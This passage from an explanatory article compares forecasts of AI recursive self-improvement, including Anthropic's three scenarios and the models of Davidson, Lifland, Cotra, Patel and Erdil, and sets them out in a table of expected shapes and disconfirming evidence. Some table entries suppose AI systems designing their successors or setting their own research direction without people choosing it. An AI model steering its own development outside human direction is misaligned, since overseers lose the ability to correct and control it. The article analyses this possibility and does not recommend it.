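In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors. People mostly oversee and check the work, and the pace depends on the available computing power and how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the essay's two lead writers, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60 percent chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

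Even the third scenario needn't produce a jump outside the laboratory. Anthropic points out that a smarter AI would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously and accepts that it could break his framework, which treats AI as a normal technology. But he argues that no milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

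### The forecasts compared

The observations in the last column follow from each forecast's assumptions. The forecasters themselves didn't propose them as tests.

| Forecast | Expected shape | Main driver | What would slow it | What would count against it by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Accelerating growth, mostly around 2040 | Spending on chips, then AI researchers | Duplicated work and tasks AI can't do | AI able to do nearly every job |
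| Davidson and Houlden | A burst of acceleration after full automation, ending near software's limits | Software progress alone | Low r, or too few chips for experiments | A company automates all its research and its pace barely changes |
| Lifland and colleagues | The current bend continues, then accelerates | Better AI judgement about research | Slower progress on judgement, or a deliberate pause | Leading companies still depend on human researchers |
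| Cotra's extrapolation | Accelerating growth within a year | A researcher speed-up that keeps compounding | Ideas that get harder to find | Progress still runs at about twice its old pace |
| Patel | A burst once AI matches the best researchers | Persistent search on well-defined problems | Slow, expensive experiments | AI still needs people to define most research problems |
| Erdil | Most likely no explosion before 2029 | Growth in chips and data as well as better software | Limited supplies of both | Progress keeps accelerating with a fixed supply of chips |
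| Anthropic: stall | A curve that flattens | Diminishing returns to scale | A new idea would restart growth | Scores keep rising at the 2026 pace |
| Anthropic: compounding gains | Faster progress, limited by people | AI labour under human direction | Human review and decisions | Progress falls back to its old rate, or AI sets its own direction |
| Anthropic: full self-improvement | Acceleration limited by computing power | AI that designs its successors | Shortage of computing power | People still choose the directions and judge the results |

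Some impressive achievements in 2027 wouldn't be evidence for either view. Erdil, despite his median of 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store within the year, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027 would expect those too. The pace of progress inside a company whose chip supply had stopped growing would be much better evidence for distinguishing the two views, but no leading company plans to stop buying chips.
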